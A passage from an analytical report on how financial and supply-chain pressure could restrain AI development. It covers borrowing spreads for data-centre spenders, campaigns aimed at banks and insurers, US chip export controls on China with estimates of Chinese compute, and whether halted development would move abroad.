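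Borrowing costs give some idea of how much doubts about returns mattered. Lenders demand a higher interest rate from a company than from the US government, and the difference is called the spread. In 2026 the spread on ten-year bonds rose by about 0.5 percentage points for the largest data-centre spenders but only 0.2 points for strong industrial companies with no link to AI, so something specific to AI added about 0.3 points. That is roughly ten times as much as Nvidia's cost of capital would rise if all socially conscious investors refused to hold its shares, though the comparison is loose because one figure is for debt and the other for shares.

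Moratoriums probably explain little of that 0.3 points. Companies such as Alphabet and Meta have large profits from advertising and can build in other states or countries, so a freeze in one state hardly threatens their ability to repay. The amount they are borrowing and doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify it are better explanations. Even in Singapore, where American ballot measures don't apply, the head of the bank OCBC said it was structuring AI deals to make sure the cash would be available.

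Smaller borrowers have more reason to fear moratoriums. Analysts at the investment firm Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave as companies that construction delays could hurt. Lenders were checking the deadlines in leases and the conditions under which a technology company could cancel. If a moratorium delays a building, the tenant may be able to leave, and the developer would still have a loan but no rent. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 35% during the year, but most of its business also depends on continued demand for AI, so we can't tell from the share price whether investors feared delays or weaker demand more.

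I think full loan books and doubts about returns came first, the market fall was the trigger, and moratoriums were an added worry that matters most for unbuilt projects.

Borrowers could still find money. Nebius took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup in the month it gave up on its bonds. Insurers and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, now finance data centres alongside banks, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. In August Nvidia announced vehicles worth more than $500 billion with six large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to help its customers pay for data centres and chips.

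This gives AI borrowers more replacement lenders than coal companies had. But these are neutral investors, who lend only while they expect to profit. If they also lose confidence, a bank that leaves becomes much harder to replace. South Africa's lenders lost confidence in this way in 1985. However, South Africa had to repay most of its loans within a year, and a company that has sold ten-year bonds has far more time.

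### Campaigns aimed at AI's bankers and insurers

SOC Investment Group has come closest to running an organised campaign aimed at AI's bankers. On 21 October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, the banks preparing Anthropic's first public share sale, to postpone the sale. In November it urged pension funds to be cautious about buying the shares. It had sent investors a similar warning before SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, sold shares to the public.

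Pressing the banks at this stage makes sense because the money from a first share sale goes to the company. But SOC's complaints are mostly about governance and profits, and it does not ask for a change in AI policy. There is no sign that any of the three banks agreed to wait, and a bank that withdrew would lose its fees to a competitor.

No campaign seems to be asking banks to adopt policies against lending to AI data centres, as 82 banks did for coal. Even the founder of Climate First Bank, which was created to fight climate change, is not part of the movement against data centres, though he wants more forethought in how developers build and finance them (Crosman (2026), in *Climate First's CEO on why he's not a data-center hater*).

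Refusing AI developers on moral grounds might also put a bank in conflict with Trump's order against turning away lawful businesses, whereas the risk that a project will lose its permit is an ordinary financial reason to refuse. Campaigners may therefore have more success with evidence about a project's permits, lawsuits and water supply than with moral arguments, if the evidence reaches the bank in the year before construction, while the loan is still under discussion.

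Insurers have attracted even less attention. Banks review a data centre's insurance before they lend, so an insurer that refused to cover a project could also delay its loan. Campaigners rated insurers' coal policies for years before mines began to lose cover, and nobody seems to have started doing the same for AI.

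## Chip export controls and pressure on chip suppliers

An AI company can often replace a lender, but it has almost no alternative if it loses its supply of advanced chips. The United States has used this dependence against China since 2022, so its export controls are the largest test so far of cutting off an AI industry's compute. The controls left Chinese companies with far fewer chips than they wanted. There is no sign that the controls made the Chinese government more cautious about AI, and they probably strengthened its determination to produce chips domestically. Private campaigners have much less power over chip companies than governments do.

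### Why chips look like a good pressure point

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia designs in California. According to the research group Epoch AI, ASML, in the Netherlands, is almost the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

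American law also covers many foreign products made with American technology, so the US government can restrict TSMC's sales as well as Nvidia's. The Dutch government limits ASML's exports to China too.

The finished chips are nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute.

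### The American rules and their reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. In October 2022 it required a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on calculating speed and on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by slowing only the connections between chips and selling the modified versions as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for the models that made it famous.

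BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but about 15% of the computing power of its H200 chip. As a result, it runs models well but is poor for training them.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Nvidia designs the H20 |
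| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Sales stop until July, when the US relents |
| May 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's worldwide licensing system | It never takes effect |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | First deliveries in August |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries | Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments to China |

The Chinese government also blocked sales. After the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, according to Energy Daily. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption of refusing licences for the more powerful H200, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that up to a million chips could now go to China. But Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, according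 to reports cited by TIME.

In July Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of training chips (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Each buyer was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If each cost about $30,000, that was around 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the rule could have allowed.

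Nvidia stopped during a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November while the board investigated press claims of a romance between him and a woman recruited by Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the claims groundless. Days later, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from renting chips there, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

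The scandal may have hastened the rule, but officials were already moving towards it. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are.

### How much compute China has and how much it lost

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match their computing speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's.

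| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

The true total could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mostly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they rent or smuggle. In November 2026, BIS tried to close the largest source in the table. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology companies Tencent and Alibaba have since warned of delays and may cut their expansion plans.

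Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines one estimate based on chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers with another based on dealers selling banned chips inside China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, including $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips that prosecutors say staff at the server maker Supermicro diverted. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators detect 10% of it, the total is eight times as large as if they detect 80%.

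Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can replace few of the chips Nvidia no longer sells in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, and its manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese chipmakers have overtaken Nvidia's share of their home market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), but that market is short of chips.

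Before the 2023 rules, China and a few smaller restricted markets bought 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre products. If the loss were a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would be roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents, far more than China's entire stock. This is probably an overestimate, because Chinese companies have less to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

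*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much 2026-made compute as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The Institute warned against the sales, and its lowest figures assume heavy Chinese demand, but even its most cautious figures imply that the controls deprived China of a great deal of compute.

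### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag is longer.

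One explanation is that Chinese engineers learned to get more out of fewer chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards training and running models with fewer chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal essay on the race between the two countries, cites a Brookings Institution argument that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress in this way. But DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, so an American lab with ten times the chips can use those methods too.

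Chinese companies also learn from American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers, which takes far less compute than making the same discoveries from scratch. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than it limits the quality of their best model.

### Whether the controls changed Chinese policy

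The United States did not tie its chip export controls to any demand about China's AI policy. BIS (2023) described their aim as restricting China's ability to modernise its military, and no change in China's AI rules would have ended them. By contrast, countries that imposed sanctions on South Africa demanded that its government end apartheid. China does regulate AI, and since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities, but those rules mainly serve its own aims of censorship and social order.

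China's chip policy did change. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, writes that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) quotes market sources who say that by July 2026 Beijing was directly pressing AI companies to buy Chinese chips. The Brussels think tank Bruegel notes that China's economic plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve chip breakthroughs.

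Jin and colleagues found another response by tracking forks, copies of a software project that programmers make to change it, around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American ones. They interpret this as a shift towards open models that no foreign government can cut off. But the increase is small, and Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the controls.

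DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) also points out that China's ambitions in advanced technology go back decades, so some of the spending on chips would have happened anyway. Both MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and the Institute for Progress expected Beijing to keep supporting its chipmakers even if American chips were available. Beijing's refusal of the H20 in 2025 supports that view. But it came after three years of controls, when Chinese officials had good reason to think that the United States might cut off supplies again, so the controls may have created distrust that lifting them could not undo.

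Supporters of the controls can accept all of this, because they wanted to reduce China's capacity and never expected to change its mind. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about access to the compute that advanced AI needs, and that the chip industry is secondary. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. So far the controls have mostly succeeded in limiting China's capacity. That isn't enough for a campaign that wants a government to adopt safety rules, because a government short of chips can still refuse to regulate the ones it has.

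### What private campaigners can do

Lobbying has had the clearest effect, and companies have done much of it. Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. BIS cancelled the system in May 2025 for reasons that matched the industry's criticisms, according to Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly for strict controls, which also hold back his Chinese competitors.

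In late 2025 some members of Congress tried to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal, and Congress left it out of the annual defence law. A month later BIS put a similar condition into the H200 rule. Applicants must show that their exports won't reduce the supply available to American customers, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

While factories can't meet demand, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company goes to another buyer, quite possibly an American lab. The export controls changed who got the compute but probably did little to reduce the total, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit dangerous AI everywhere.

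Campaigns aimed at suppliers have mostly concerned war. Investigators found chips from Texas Instruments in Russian weapons, and in 2023 ethical investors proposed that the company report on how it checks for misuse by customers, but shareholders voted the proposal down. Microsoft employees protested for more than a year against their company's work for the Israeli military. In September 2025, after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off some of the unit's services. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

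A campaign to make Nvidia or TSMC refuse AI labs would be much harder. Huntingdon's banks left because its account was worth little to them, whereas AI is most of Nvidia's business. If one customer cancelled an order under pressure, another would take the chips. Days after Huang resigned, Nvidia reported a 103% rise in quarterly revenue (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). Those sales came before the resignation, but they suggest that losing one customer would matter little.

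Governments would also resist. American officials see Nvidia as a national advantage, and Taiwan's leaders see TSMC as part of the island's protection against China. Campaigners who seriously threatened either company's output could expect at least as much backlash as Huntingdon's opponents faced.

Stigma may have more effect than lost sales. Nvidia gave up a lawful business in China in the same week that officials and reporters were questioning its loyalty, and its board now supervises export compliance directly. Beijing's limits on purchases may have contributed to the decision. If embarrassment was the reason, it came from a spy scandal rather than concerns about AI safety.

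### Whether development would move abroad

Opponents of AI regulation argue that if one country restrains its companies, development will move to another. The chip controls give this argument some support, because Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips rented them in Malaysia and elsewhere. Similarly, American data centre developers blocked in one county look for land in the next. Moving a data centre at least helps the people who complained about its noise or water use, but it does little to reduce the risk that a model trained there could help someone make a biological weapon.

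If the United States alone stopped developing more advanced models for a year, Chinese labs progressing at even half their present speed would make six months' progress, enough to close a three-month gap. American programmers could also download the Chinese models, which Jin and colleagues found are already popular with them.

The main reply is that compute is harder to move than a company's headquarters. Huawei would need many years to match Nvidia's output, so a rival country could take over American development at full scale only with American-designed chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. The data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez includes an export ban for this reason, and the November rule shows that BIS can also restrict the chips that foreign data centres rent out. But governments don't always want to use this power. In July BIS allowed the United Arab Emirates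 government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence.

Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. If Chinese labs save compute by copying methods and answers from American models, they would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. Nobody knows by how much, and a lab with strong researchers could probably keep improving its models without copying.

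*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues instead that a country which drops safety rules to stay ahead gives up lasting protection for a lead that rivals can erase within months. This is a good argument against dropping rules that would barely slow a company down, such as outside testing. It is a weaker argument for a long halt by one country, because a competitor that had not promised to halt would then take the lead.

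A halt that covered both countries would avoid the problem, and it would be easier to enforce because advanced chips have few suppliers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together limit almost everyone's supply of new advanced chips. They would still have to deal with the millions of chips already installed, and China would have to trust governments that have spent four years restricting its access to chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so these governments will probably keep this power for the rest of the decade.
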